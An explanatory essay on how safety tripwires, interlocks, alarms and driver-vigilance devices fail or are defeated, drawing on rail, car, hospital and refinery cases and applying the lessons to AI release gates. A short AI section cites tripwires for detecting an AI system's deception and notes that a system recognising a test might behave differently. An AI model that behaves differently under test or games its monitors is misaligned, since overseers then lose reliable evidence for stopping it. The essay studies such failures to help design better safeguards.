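# Why safety tripwires are defeated: how monitors and interlocks are bypassed, and what this means for AI safety gates

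## What a tripwire is, and the ways it can fail to stop a hazard

A safety tripwire is a mechanism that monitors a system for a sign of danger and, when the sign appears, stops the system or alerts someone to stop it. The name comes from the wire soldiers stretch across a path to set off a flare or a charge when someone walks into it. Engineers fit tripwires to presses, boilers, chemical reactors, trains, medical equipment and computers, usually under other names such as trip, interlock or shutdown system. Writers on AI use the word for mechanisms that would halt an AI system if there were evidence that it had become dangerous. AI developers now place comparable checks before the training, release and use of their models.

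A tripwire does nothing visible while the machine stays within its limit, so a working tripwire looks the same as a broken one. Its owner may find out which it is only when the machine crosses that limit.

### Sensor, decision rule and action

A tripwire is a chain of three parts. A sensor measures something, a decision rule compares the measurement with a limit, and an action follows when the measurement is on the wrong side of the limit.

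The hinged cover over the blades of a bakery's dough mixer is an example of a tripwire. When shut, the cover presses a switch, which is the sensor. The decision rule is built into the wiring, which lets current reach the motor only while the switch is pressed. When someone lifts the cover, a contactor (a heavy electrical relay) performs the action by opening and cutting power to the motor.

A chemical plant has the same chain on a larger scale. A high-pressure trip consists of a pressure sensor, a computer and a shutdown valve. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refinery engineering trade journal PTQ, treats the three as a single safety function because none of them protects anything alone. In its guidance on control systems, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also counts the power supply, compressed air and wiring as parts of the safety system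 whenever the stop depends on them. HSE warns there that actuators, the valves and contactors at the end of the chain, are frequently the least reliable part of the tripping process.

The switch on the mixer measures the position of the cover, not whether a hand is near the blades. Most tripwires likewise rely on a proxy signal, a quantity that stands in for the hazard because it is easier to measure.

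### Who or what carries out the stop

Several devices share this chain and differ in the last link.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | Who or what carries out the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | A required condition does not hold, such as a closed guard | The machine's control circuit, which withholds or cuts the power |
| Trip | A measurement passes a set limit | An automatic valve, breaker or brake |
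| Alarm | A measurement passes a set limit | A person who notices the alarm and acts on it |
| Dead-man device | The operator lets go of a handle or pedal | The machine's own brake or cut-out |
| Watchdog timer | A program stops sending its regular "still running" signal | A separate timer, which restarts the computer or shuts it down |
| Release gate | An AI model fails a required test, or has not yet taken it | People with the authority to withhold further training or release |

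ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is not closed. An interlock blocks an action before it begins, whereas a trip responds to a process that has already left its safe range. An interlock resets itself when the guard is closed, which allows the machine to run again. HSE advises that a trip should stay tripped until somebody resets it, unless there is a good reason for it not to.

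Unlike the other entries in the table, alarms and release gates stop nothing unless a person decides to act. HSE assumes that a plant operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training, the failure rate may fall to one in a hundred, but HSE accepts no lower figure. If an alarm has to prevent an accident, an assessment of its reliability therefore has to include the operator. The people who decide at a release gate usually have days rather than minutes, which should help, but they may also want the model released.

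### Demand, fail-safe design and time

A demand is an occasion when the system needs its tripwire, such as when someone lifts the mixer's cover while the blades are turning or the pressure in a vessel climbs past its limit. Where demands come no more than once a year, engineers measure the tripwire's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Multiplying the rate of demands by this probability gives a rough rate at which hazards get through. Suppose a tank threatens to overflow once every two years and its only protection is an alarm that the operator misses one time in ten. The tank then overflows about once in twenty years. If the operator missed the alarm only one time in a hundred, it would overflow about once in two hundred years.

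The number of overflows depends on both factors. If a worn controller lets the tank level drift, demands on the alarm become more frequent and more overflows get through, even though nobody has touched the alarm. For this reason, HSE asks designers to consider how the ordinary control system fails, even where it has no safety duty.

Fail-safe design arranges the chain so that a fault in it causes the stop. In one common design, compressed air holds a valve open against a spring, and if the air supply fails, the spring shuts the valve. Engineers call the electrical equivalent "de-energise to trip" because the machine runs only while current flows through the circuit, so a cut wire stops it just as a genuine trip would. Similarly, in the 4–20 milliamp loop that many plants use for sensor signals, a healthy sensor always sends at least 4 milliamps, so a reading of zero means a broken wire rather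 than a low measurement.

Fail-safe design suits hazards that end when the power goes off, but some chemical reactions keep heating after the plant has shut down. A safe state then requires active measures, such as emergency cooling or injecting a substance that halts the reaction. These measures need pumps, power and stock in the tank, any of which can be missing. Fail-safe design also doesn't catch a valve that has rusted open or a sensor stuck at a normal reading. Such silent failures disable the tripwire and show up only during a test or when the tripwire is needed. Periodic proof tests are meant to reveal them.

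A tripwire that works correctly can still act too late. It must detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the hazard develops. Process engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives the usual definition in its glossary entry *Process Safety Time*: the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The entry adds that the response should be quick enough under worst-case conditions, so being quick enough on average is not sufficient.

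Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, turned the idea into a calculation. They start the clock at the alarm's set point, since nobody can respond before then:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a unit in a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical, and checked the estimates with a dynamic simulation. At one compressor the gas normally left at 62 °C, the alarm sounded at 80 °C, and the equipment's limit was 120 °C. The industry guideline they cite recommends giving the operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The 40-degree margin between the alarm and the limit lasts 20 minutes only if the temperature rises by no more than 2 degrees a minute, and in the simulation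 it rose much faster. The pressure in the column and the liquid level at its base also changed too fast, and Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of safety in any of these cases. Even if the alarms had worked flawlessly, the operator would have run out of time. Hazards this fast need an automatic trip, and a common rule of thumb is that the trip should respond within half the process safety time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes that fraction as apparently a judgement about how much caution is appropriate.

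The dough mixer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Cutting the current does not stop heavy blades at once, and a hand can reach them in about a second. When a machine takes longer to stop than a person takes to reach in, designers can delay the person by adding guard locking, which by ISO's definition keeps the guard shut until the risk has ceased. Washing machine doors work this way.

### Breakage, defeat and unwatched paths

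When a hazard gets past a tripwire, investigators need to know which of three things happened, because the remedies have little in common.

A tripwire can fail because the device is broken. The Society of Operations Engineers (SOE) reports that an engineer opened an interlocked gate and went into a machine, relying on the gate to keep the machine still. The interlock had failed, and the machine restarted. Better components, duplicate sensors and regular proof tests reduce such failures.

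A tripwire can also fail because somebody has defeated it, that is, made it ineffective while the machine went on running. ISO's definition covers only defeat that a designer could reasonably foresee, in which somebody puts an interlock out of operation or bypasses it, by hand or with readily available objects. Its examples of such objects include coins, keys, adhesive tape, string and spare parts of the interlock itself. A defeated device may be in excellent condition, and installing a stronger one doesn't remove the reason somebody had for defeating it. An override, by contrast, is a built-in and authorised way to suspend a tripwire, but it leaves the machine just as exposed if nobody cancels it.

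In the remaining case, the tripwire works exactly as specified, but the danger takes a path it does not monitor. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who collected accident cases, describes an example in *Chapter 33. Control* of his book *What Went Wrong?*. A plant drew its firefighting water from a supply that normally had ample pressure. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the alarm they built detected low pressure. When it sounded, staff made another supply available. One day someone shut off the water by mistake. The water already in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound, even though the plant had no supply to fight a fire with.

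This kind of failure is the hardest to find in advance. A technician who tested Kletz's alarm by lowering the pressure at the sensor would have heard it sound and recorded a pass. Adding two more pressure sensors to the same pipe and taking a vote among the three is a standard defence against random faults, but here all three would have read high pressure. Only someone who asked how the water could be missing while the pressure stayed high would have found the gap, and that question should have been asked when the alarm was being specified.

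### Tripwires in the literature on AI

The term became familiar in AI through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which examines how people might keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom divides the methods into motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Tripwires are a form of capability control, along with boxing (cutting the system off from the outside world), incentives for good behaviour, and stunting (restricting its abilities or its information). He describes tripwires as mechanisms to "automatically detect and react to various kinds of containment failure or attempted transgression".

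*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists behaviour, ability and content as things such a tripwire could test. A behaviour tripwire might respond to an attempt to open a forbidden network connection, and an ability tripwire to a sudden jump in test scores. A content tripwire would look inside the system for signs of, for example, a plan to deceive its operators. Each needs a sensor, a rule and an action, just as the mixer does. Of the three, the ability tripwire is most similar to today's capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt under a developer's policy or a law.

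The guide describes testing the system without its knowledge, a precaution with no counterpart in a bakery, because a system that recognised the test might behave differently during it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that predates *Superintelligence*, groups similar measures under "checks and balances", meant to catch dangerous behaviour in its early stages and then, presumably, end the run. It judges them "probably too uncertain to rely on" and expects more from work on the system's motivation. That judgement concerns machines much cleverer than their makers and carries less weight for weaker systems; the paper finds some traps important during early development and nearly useless later. The reading-group guide raises a separate objection that applies at any level of ability. It says that tripwires, like boxing and stunting,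 seem to stall a dangerous system without providing a way to use it safely, so the developer still has to decide what to do next.

### Where the errors enter

HSE examined when people make the mistakes that defeat control systems by sorting 34 incidents according to the phase of work in which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a notice for facilities managers, gives the percentage for each phase. The incident counts below are calculated from these percentages, and the last column lists the tripwire work that belongs to each phase.

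| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents (of 34) | Work on a tripwire in that phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 | Choosing the signal, the threshold, the response time and who may override |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 | Building the chain, keeping it independent, making it fail safe |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 | Fitting it and testing the whole chain for the first time |
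| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 | Proof tests, repairs, day-to-day use of overrides |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 | New limits, new software, new uses of the machine |

Specification and design together make up 59%, so about three-fifths of the failures were in place before anyone had installed the equipment.

These figures deserve some caution. The analysis dates from 1995, and the second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints it unchanged and maintains that the findings still apply. By then, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet had outlined plans, in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, for a successor with more incidents. The analysis covers only 34 incidents, so a single one moves a share by three percentage points. Even if they had been a random sample, the 44% would be compatible with a true share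 anywhere between about 29% and 61%. The sample wasn't random, because HSE wanted case studies that showed how people could have prevented obvious defects, and specification errors look especially obvious in hindsight. The incidents also involve control systems of every kind, including tripwires, and like any collection of accidents they leave out the devices that worked.

The sample can still support the modest claim that serious errors occur in every phase, and that many occur before there is any hardware to test. Kletz's water alarm shows why the early errors do so much harm. Once the designers had chosen pressure as the signal, careful installation and maintenance could not correct the mistake. It therefore makes sense to make decisions about a tripwire in the order in which they constrain one another: what to measure, where to set the threshold, who may override it, how to test it, and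 how to keep it independent of the system it protects. The seven incidents that began with a later change are a reason to review these decisions in the same order whenever somebody modifies the machine.

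## Choosing a signal that stands for the hazard

Designers must first decide what a tripwire should measure, and they can seldom measure the hazard itself. No instrument directly measures a train driver's attention. Other hazards lie in the future, such as a train overturning on the next bend, and a minute beforehand that train looks like any other. Sometimes a direct measurement exists but costs too much or arrives too late. Designers therefore settle for a proxy, a signal that usually changes when the danger appears.

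A designer can judge a proxy by listing the states in which the signal looks safe while the hazard is present. The designer first describes the hazard without reference to the sensor, then asks, for each way the hazard could arise, what the sensor would read and what might hold the reading there. For Kletz's firefighting water alarm, the list would have included a shut valve with pressure trapped in the pipe. One remedy would be a switch that shows when the valve is shut.

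For each state on the list, the designer needs to change the signal, add another that reads differently in that state, or accept the gap and record who accepted it. If the monitored party could recognise a test and behave well while it lasts, that state belongs on the list too.

A signal that misses some cases of the hazard also limits the benefit of more reliable hardware. Suppose an unconscious driver's leg would hold a safety pedal down in one faint out of five, and the wiring and brakes fail once in every thousand times they are needed. The train then fails to stop in 20.08% of faints. Making the wiring and brakes ten times as reliable lowers that only to 20.01%.

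### The dead-man pedal at Waterfall

On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. Nobody had commissioned its data loggers, so the investigators worked out the next minute and a half from signal logs and simulations. Their final report, NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, gives this sequence:

1. The train pulled out normally at 07:12:51.
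2. Shortly after it cleared the platform, the power lever went to full. The driver either moved it there and then became incapacitated, or moved it while losing control of his body.
3. The train accelerated for about 70 seconds with little or no braking.
4. About 1,930 metres beyond the platform, it entered a left-hand curve at about 117 km/h. A train would overturn there at about 110 km/h.
5. All four carriages rolled over, and the train hit the supports of the overhead wires and a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

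The medical evidence pointed to a heart condition. The Tangara had a dead-man system in case the driver became incapacitated. The driver could keep its brakes off by holding a twist-grip on the power lever or by keeping a foot pedal in its middle position. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal applied the emergency brakes. The design therefore covered a foot that slipped off and a leg that pressed down hard, but not a leg that stayed still and kept the pedal in its middle position.

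Investigators tested the dead-man components after the crash and found they worked correctly. They also measured the pedal forces on this train and five other Tangara systems. Setting the pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, which a conscious driver supplied at the start. About half that force was then enough to keep it set, because the brakes came on only when the force fell to somewhere between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms. No specification gave a minimum for this release force. Every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until an indicator lit up, which confirmed that the pedal responded to a foot but did not test whether an unconscious driver's foot could keep it set.

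### What the simulation found

To find out, the investigators used a Tangara simulator at a rail training centre. They recruited three police volunteers who matched the dead driver's height and body mass, fitted a driver's foot heater in the same place as on the real train, and asked the volunteers to act as if asleep or incapacitated. Two synchronised cameras recorded their foot positions. The investigators then repeated some of the scenarios in the unused cab of a moving Tangara south of Waterfall, with qualified drivers as well as police volunteers, and got matching results.

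When volunteers weighing more than 110 kg put both feet forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs alone held it in the safe position. One foot was enough if the volunteer crossed his legs and had the seat well back. Knees wedged under the desk, or shoes wedged under the heater, also held the pedal. A limp hand sometimes kept the twist-grip in place, but the volunteers could not repeat this reliably. The driver weighed about 118 kg, and the NSW Ministry of Transport concluded that his legs had probably kept the pedal down.

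The tests used only three volunteers, who were pretending to be unconscious. Still, the main result depends on the weight of a leg, which does not change when somebody faints. A more serious limitation is that all three volunteers were as heavy as the driver. The tests therefore showed that a man of his size could hold the pedal down, but not how light a driver would have to be before the brakes came on.

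An older calculation suggests the problem went well beyond heavy drivers. In 1992, consultants compared the force needed to hold the Tangara pedal, which they took to be about 6.5 to 11 kg, with published estimates of the force a resting leg puts on a pedal. The estimates were 7.2 kg for a man of median build and 9.5 kg for a man at the 95th percentile, both within that range. The consultants concluded that the dead weight of a leg would be enough to hold the pedal for a significant share of drivers.

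The same calculation appears in *Collision between suburban electric passenger train 6369* (2001), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on an accident at Footscray, in Melbourne, 19 months before Waterfall. The driver of an empty train ran into the back of a stationary passenger train and could remember nothing of a period of less than two minutes before the collision. He was on medication and had a history of disturbed sleep. He preferred the foot pedal to the hand control, and the pedal never applied the brakes. ATSB found no sign that he had tampered with it and thought there was a strong possibility that his foot had kept pressing it without his knowing.

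### Fourteen years of warnings

The Tangara's operator, the State Rail Authority, had known of the fault since the trains were new. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote to the Tangara project manager that the weight of his legs held the pedal when he put his feet at the front of the plate, and that jamming the feet under the heater also held it. The manufacturer replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect. Three months later it accepted that it was possible in theory, but only for a driver heavier than 115 kg.

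In its second letter, the manufacturer named a condition under which the signal would look safe during an emergency, which was in effect an entry in the list of unsafe states. The authority could have checked its drivers' medical records to see who met that condition. Over the next 12 years, staff and consultants wrote risk assessments, ergonomic proposals and studies of an additional safeguard. The investigators found that the only resulting change to the dead-man system was that the handle twisted in a different direction, for occupational health reasons.

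According to Railway Gazette, the public inquiry's commissioner found that three successive safety reports had confirmed the instructor's warning, and that management had filed the reports and forgotten them. Even after the accident at Footscray, where the pedal was much like the Tangara's, the usual response was that such an accident could not happen in New South Wales.

Other safeguards had come to depend on the pedal. The authority's medical rules for drivers relied on the dead-man system always working, and examinations under those rules missed how ill the Waterfall driver was. At Footscray, the operator had let drivers with overdue medicals keep working, partly because it counted on the pedal and the automatic train stops. An undetected gap in a proxy therefore also weakens other precautions, because people relax them in the belief that the tripwire covers the hazard.

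Lawyers for the manufacturer told the investigation that nobody can design a dead-man foot pedal without limitations, and that the authority's specification had not required such a pedal. The first claim is probably true, because a resting leg might also supply any pressure that a driver can comfortably keep up for hours. But this supports adding a second, different signal, and it gave the authority no reason to treat the pedal as infallible.

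Some drivers, who had complained of strain injuries from the controls, also held the pedal down on purpose by wedging the stick of a red signalling flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators found wear marks that fitted a flagstick under a desk at the other end of the crashed train. They then checked a random sample of 29 Tangara cars and found similar marks in all of them. Eight also had a gum-like substance in the footwell, apparently to stop a stick from slipping. If the sample was truly random, this result implies with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the fleet's cabs had such marks. The marks do not show how many drivers used a flag or how often. Some may have come from maintenance staff, although the NSW Ministry of Transport thought drivers were the more likely source. The Ministry found no evidence that the driver who died had ever used a flag this way.

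### Why the guard did not stop the train

The operator's second safeguard against an incapacitated driver was the guard at the other end of the train. He could have called the driver on the intercom, signalled with a bell or pulled the emergency brake, but he did none of these.

The guard also depended on a proxy, because he couldn't see the driver and had to judge from how the train moved. High speed was a poor signal on this stretch, because in January 2003 at least 37% of trains exceeded the 75 km/h limit on the approach to the curve, and guards may have become used to speeds of up to 90 km/h. This guard also knew the driver as a cautious man. He told investigators that he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, by which time it was too late.

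Even if the guard had noticed sooner, he might have hesitated. His training had not covered how to recognise a speeding train or when to stop one. Some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver about anything, and drivers expected a guard to call them before touching the brake. He was probably also very tired. A person can interpret signs that a pedal cannot register, but this guard had about a minute to notice them, make sense of them and overrule a senior colleague.

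### Vigilance devices and habit

An unconscious driver's leg can hold a pedal down, so the proposed remedy was a vigilance device, which requires the driver to respond at intervals, for example by pressing a button when a light comes on. If the driver doesn't respond to the light, the device sounds a warning and then applies the brakes. In newer versions, ordinary driving actions such as moving the power lever count as responses, and the interval shortens as the train goes faster.

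A study for the public inquiry concluded that a device of the kind already fitted to the operator's intercity trains would have prevented the Waterfall accident. That conclusion depends heavily on the device's timing. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) describes the British version, which allows 60 seconds without activity and then about 5 seconds to respond. At Waterfall, the driver's last action came roughly 70 seconds before the train overturned, so the British timing would have left about 5 seconds to lose the 10 km/h or so that would have made the difference. At 0.83 metres per second squared, the emergency braking rate that ATSB used for Melbourne's suburban trains, losing 10 km/h takes more than 3 seconds, not counting the time brakes need to build up force. A device with British timing might therefore not have prevented the accident, though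 it could have. A train at 125 mph would travel about 3.6 kilometres in the 65 seconds that the British version allows.

ATSB's *Insufficient brake application contributes to buffer stop collision* describes a driver who remembered entering a siding and then nothing until after the impact. A medical examination found that he might have fainted from dehydration and lack of food. The recorder showed no input from him for about 25 seconds, and ATSB found that the dead-man system registered no change until the train hit the buffers. The train also had a vigilance system, but the only emergency braking was triggered by a movement of the driver's brake controller about 1.5 seconds before impact.

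Even with a shorter interval, a vigilance device measures a response, which is another proxy for attention. Drivers who press a button thousands of times learn to press it without thinking. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977) studied drivers in the laboratory and in service in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*. They found that drivers fell into a spontaneous rhythm, which let them operate the device correctly even when their vigilance was low. Mok makes the same criticism nearly half a century later and adds that the device misses microsleeps, lapses into sleep lasting only a few seconds.

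Listing the driver's states shows how much the new device adds. The states in this table are the five levels of readiness that Mok adapts from earlier rail research.

| State of the driver | Dead-man pedal | Vigilance device |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and fully occupied with driving | No action, correctly | No action, correctly |
| Alert but juggling too many tasks | No action | No action |
| Alert but doing something else, such as reading | No action | No action, as long as the driver keeps responding |
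| Awake but drowsy | No action | No action, if responding has become a habit |
| Asleep, unconscious or dead | Brakes, unless the leg holds the pedal down | Brakes, once the full cycle has run |

The vigilance device deals with the case in the bottom row, after a delay, but changes little in the middle rows. That was enough to justify fitting it to the Tangara, where the case in the bottom row had killed seven people. The device does not show that drivers are paying attention, and an operator who assumes it does repeats the mistake made with the pedal. ATSB was also concerned that extra prompts might cause problems on busy suburban lines, where trains run close together and the driver already has plenty to do.

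Rail operators have since turned to instruments that monitor the driver's face. In 2016 a tram overturned at Croydon, in south London, killing seven people. Investigators concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness, possibly in a microsleep, and recommended technology to monitor alertness. When the operator installed a device that shines infra-red light at the driver's face, the drivers' union called strikes over it, Rail Engineer reported. By the time the investigators' report came out, every Croydon tram had an in-cab device meant to detect signs of driver distraction, according to a statement carried by RailUK.

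### Hands and eyes in partly automated cars

Carmakers met the same problem when they began to sell cars that steer and brake themselves on motorways but still need the driver to watch the road. Many chose to measure torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. But torque can be present in many unsafe states. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight hung from the rim produces torque with no hand there. The sensor may also miss an attentive driver with a light grip.

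In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had found that the controls on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla responded with a software update that added checks and made warnings more prominent but did not change the cars' sensors. In April 2024, after further crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

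In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Later that year it reported that many volunteers who drove with Autopilot for several weeks had learned the timing of the attention reminders, much as train drivers had learned the timing of the vigilance button. The volunteers responded just soon enough to stop the warnings from escalating.

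A camera aimed at the driver's face detects closed eyes and a gaze turned towards a phone, so it catches the most common forms of inattention. It can't detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. European Union rules have nevertheless moved towards using the driver's gaze as the signal. They require a distraction warning on new models from July 2024 and on all new cars from July 2026.

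### Measuring the train instead of the driver

Pedals, buttons and cameras are all used to infer the driver's condition. At Waterfall the immediate danger was a train going too fast for a curve, and instruments can measure speed and position well. Automatic train protection compares the train's speed with the limit for that piece of track and brakes if the train exceeds it. It works the same way whether the driver has fainted, is daydreaming or has misread a sign. A signal closer to the harm misses fewer unsafe states, because its designers don't have to guess every cause.

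A signal closer to the hazard can also fail to prevent a collision. At Footscray, an automatic train stop detected that the train itself had passed a red signal and applied the emergency brakes as designed. The train was doing about 77 km/h and needed at least 275 metres to stop from full line speed, but the stationary train was only about 221 metres beyond the signal. The designers had assumed that a driver who passed the red signal would already have slowed to 40 km/h in response to the earlier ones, but an unconscious driver does not slow down. In the buffer-stop collision, a similar device had nothing to detect because the siding had no stop signal for the train to pass.

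Cost and time are the larger obstacles. In January 2005, the inquiry into Waterfall recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver, and that the operator introduce automatic train protection within a reasonable time. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), by Australia's national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, records the government's reply that nearly all the operator's passenger trains already had two of the following defences: dead-man controls, vigilance devices and train stops. Introducing automatic train protection in the form recommended meant replacing all the lineside signalling on the network and equipping every train that used it. In 2016 the regulator accepted a simpler version. ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020) lists that recommendation as still open in March 2020. The Tangara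 installation, originally due in June 2018, was then forecast for September 2022.

An operator in that position has to rely on the weaker proxy for years, perhaps decades. It can use the list of unsafe states to decide which precautions to keep up in the meantime. For the Tangara, these would have been stricter medicals for heavier drivers and practice for guards in stopping a speeding train.

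## Setting the threshold so that alarms are still believed

After choosing a signal, designers have to decide how far it may move before the tripwire acts. A threshold close to the normal range catches nearly every dangerous event but also trips on many harmless ones. Moving it further out avoids most of these false alarms but misses more of the dangerous events. A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given sensor, reducing one increases the other.

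A low alarm threshold protects people only while they keep responding to the alarms. The reason for setting it low is that a missed event may kill someone, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. But when most alarms are false, people check them more slowly, stop checking or switch the device off, and then they can miss the events the low threshold was meant to catch.

### How many alarms are real

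Suppose a monitor screens a million cases, which might be hours of a patient's heartbeat, parcels at an airport or actions taken by an AI agent. One case in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor detects 99% of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones.

- The million cases include 100 dangerous ones. The monitor detects 99 and misses one.
- The other 999,900 cases are safe. The monitor raises an alarm in 1% of them, which makes 9,999 false alarms.
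- Staff therefore receive 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. That is 0.98%, or about one in a hundred.

For any monitor, if p is the proportion of cases that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The monitor is "99% accurate" in the sense that it raises an alarm in 99% of dangerous cases. Only about 1% of its alarms are real, because safe cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Someone who hears an alarm needs to know this second figure, and may wrongly assume that it is also 99%.

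| Version of the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.98% |
| One case in 100 is dangerous | 50% |
| One case in a million is dangerous | 0.01% |
| The monitor detects every dangerous case | 0.99% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9% |
| A second, independent check follows each alarm | 49% |

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, but halving the false-alarm rate almost doubles it. The share also falls as the hazard becomes rarer, so a plant that improves its ordinary controls makes its alarms less credible.

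The last row assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first. The second check leaves about 100 false alarms and removes one real alarm, so overall detection falls from 99% to 98%. The gain depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If half of the false alarms also trigger the second check, perhaps because it uses the same data, about 5,000 remain and only one alarm in fifty is real.

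### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold also removes false alarms, but it causes more missed events. The next table models readings from safe and dangerous cases as two bell curves of the same width, spaced so that the second row reproduces the example.

| False-alarm rate at this threshold | Dangerous cases missed, out of 100 | False alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are real |
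|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 0.1 | 59,100 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 45% |

Safety also depends on how often staff respond correctly to alarms, so the bottom row may not be the least safe in practice. If staff respond correctly to nine alarms in ten, HSE's working assumption for a well-designed system, they catch about 74 of the 100 dangerous cases at the highest threshold. To catch as many at the 1% threshold, they would have to act on three alarms in four, even though 99 out of 100 are false. If they acted on only one alarm in ten, they would catch ten.

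Alarms can be acceptable even when few of them are real. If one alarm in a hundred is real, responding is worthwhile when missing a real event would be more than about a hundred times worse than making an unnecessary check. This is easily true if the check is a glance at a camera screen, but may not be if it requires shutting down a refinery.

### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospitals have measured this problem more closely than most industries. Monitors in intensive care sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or oxygen level leaves a set range. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* summarises the international standard for medical alarms, under which an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. A non-actionable alarm may still be accurate. *Alarm-Related Workload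 in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a brief drop in blood oxygen that needs no treatment.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 adults in intensive care. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Audible alarms of all kinds came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

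Other estimates vary with the type of alarm and the definition used. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false. In the research behind the annotation method, fewer than 23% were actionable. These figures measure different things, but all of them imply that when a nurse hears an alarm, the patient probably needs nothing.

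Staff learn to expect that. The standard defines alarm fatigue as a loss of sensitivity that leads to a delayed, inadequate, inappropriate or absent response. Nurses have ignored alarms or turned them off when they should not have, and American regulators have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, made safer alarm systems a national goal.

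The most direct remedy is to fit the alarm limits to the patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a recent review of nursing studies, includes an American study in which Clemenson and Tellson adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, and the researchers found no loss of safety. If 23% of alarms had needed action before the change, a cut of that size would raise the share to only about 34%.

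The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on noise. The review's studies of adjusted limits and staff training are a quasi-experiment, several quality-improvement projects and a qualitative study. None is a randomised trial. Alarms are frequent enough for a single ward to measure a 43% drop in a few weeks, but missed emergencies are rare. If a ward sees none in 300 patients, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in a hundred.

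Nurses also need time to adjust the limits. Competing demands and alarm fatigue itself can keep them from making the changes that would relieve the fatigue. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with software intended to help nurses adjust the limits, installed on the monitors of a 56-bed unit.

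Engineers have mostly worked on a different part of the problem. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review of 69 publications, found that most tried to remove technically false alarms, such as those from a loose sensor. The review reported strong evidence that software can reduce alarm fatigue, but called for more work on accurate alarms that require no action, which even a perfect sensor would produce.

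### Too many alarms at once at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, some hours after a lightning storm had disturbed the plant. HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds on average. Even at 30 seconds per alarm, the two operators could have handled only 44 without a pause.

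Many of these alarms were probably true, so the base-rate calculation does not explain this case. A fault in one part of a refinery pushes dozens of other measurements out of range, each with its own alarm. Every threshold may look sensible when an engineer reviews it alone, but together they can still set off so many alarms that operators miss the one that matters.

The operators had other difficulties. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE concluded only that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, not that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion.

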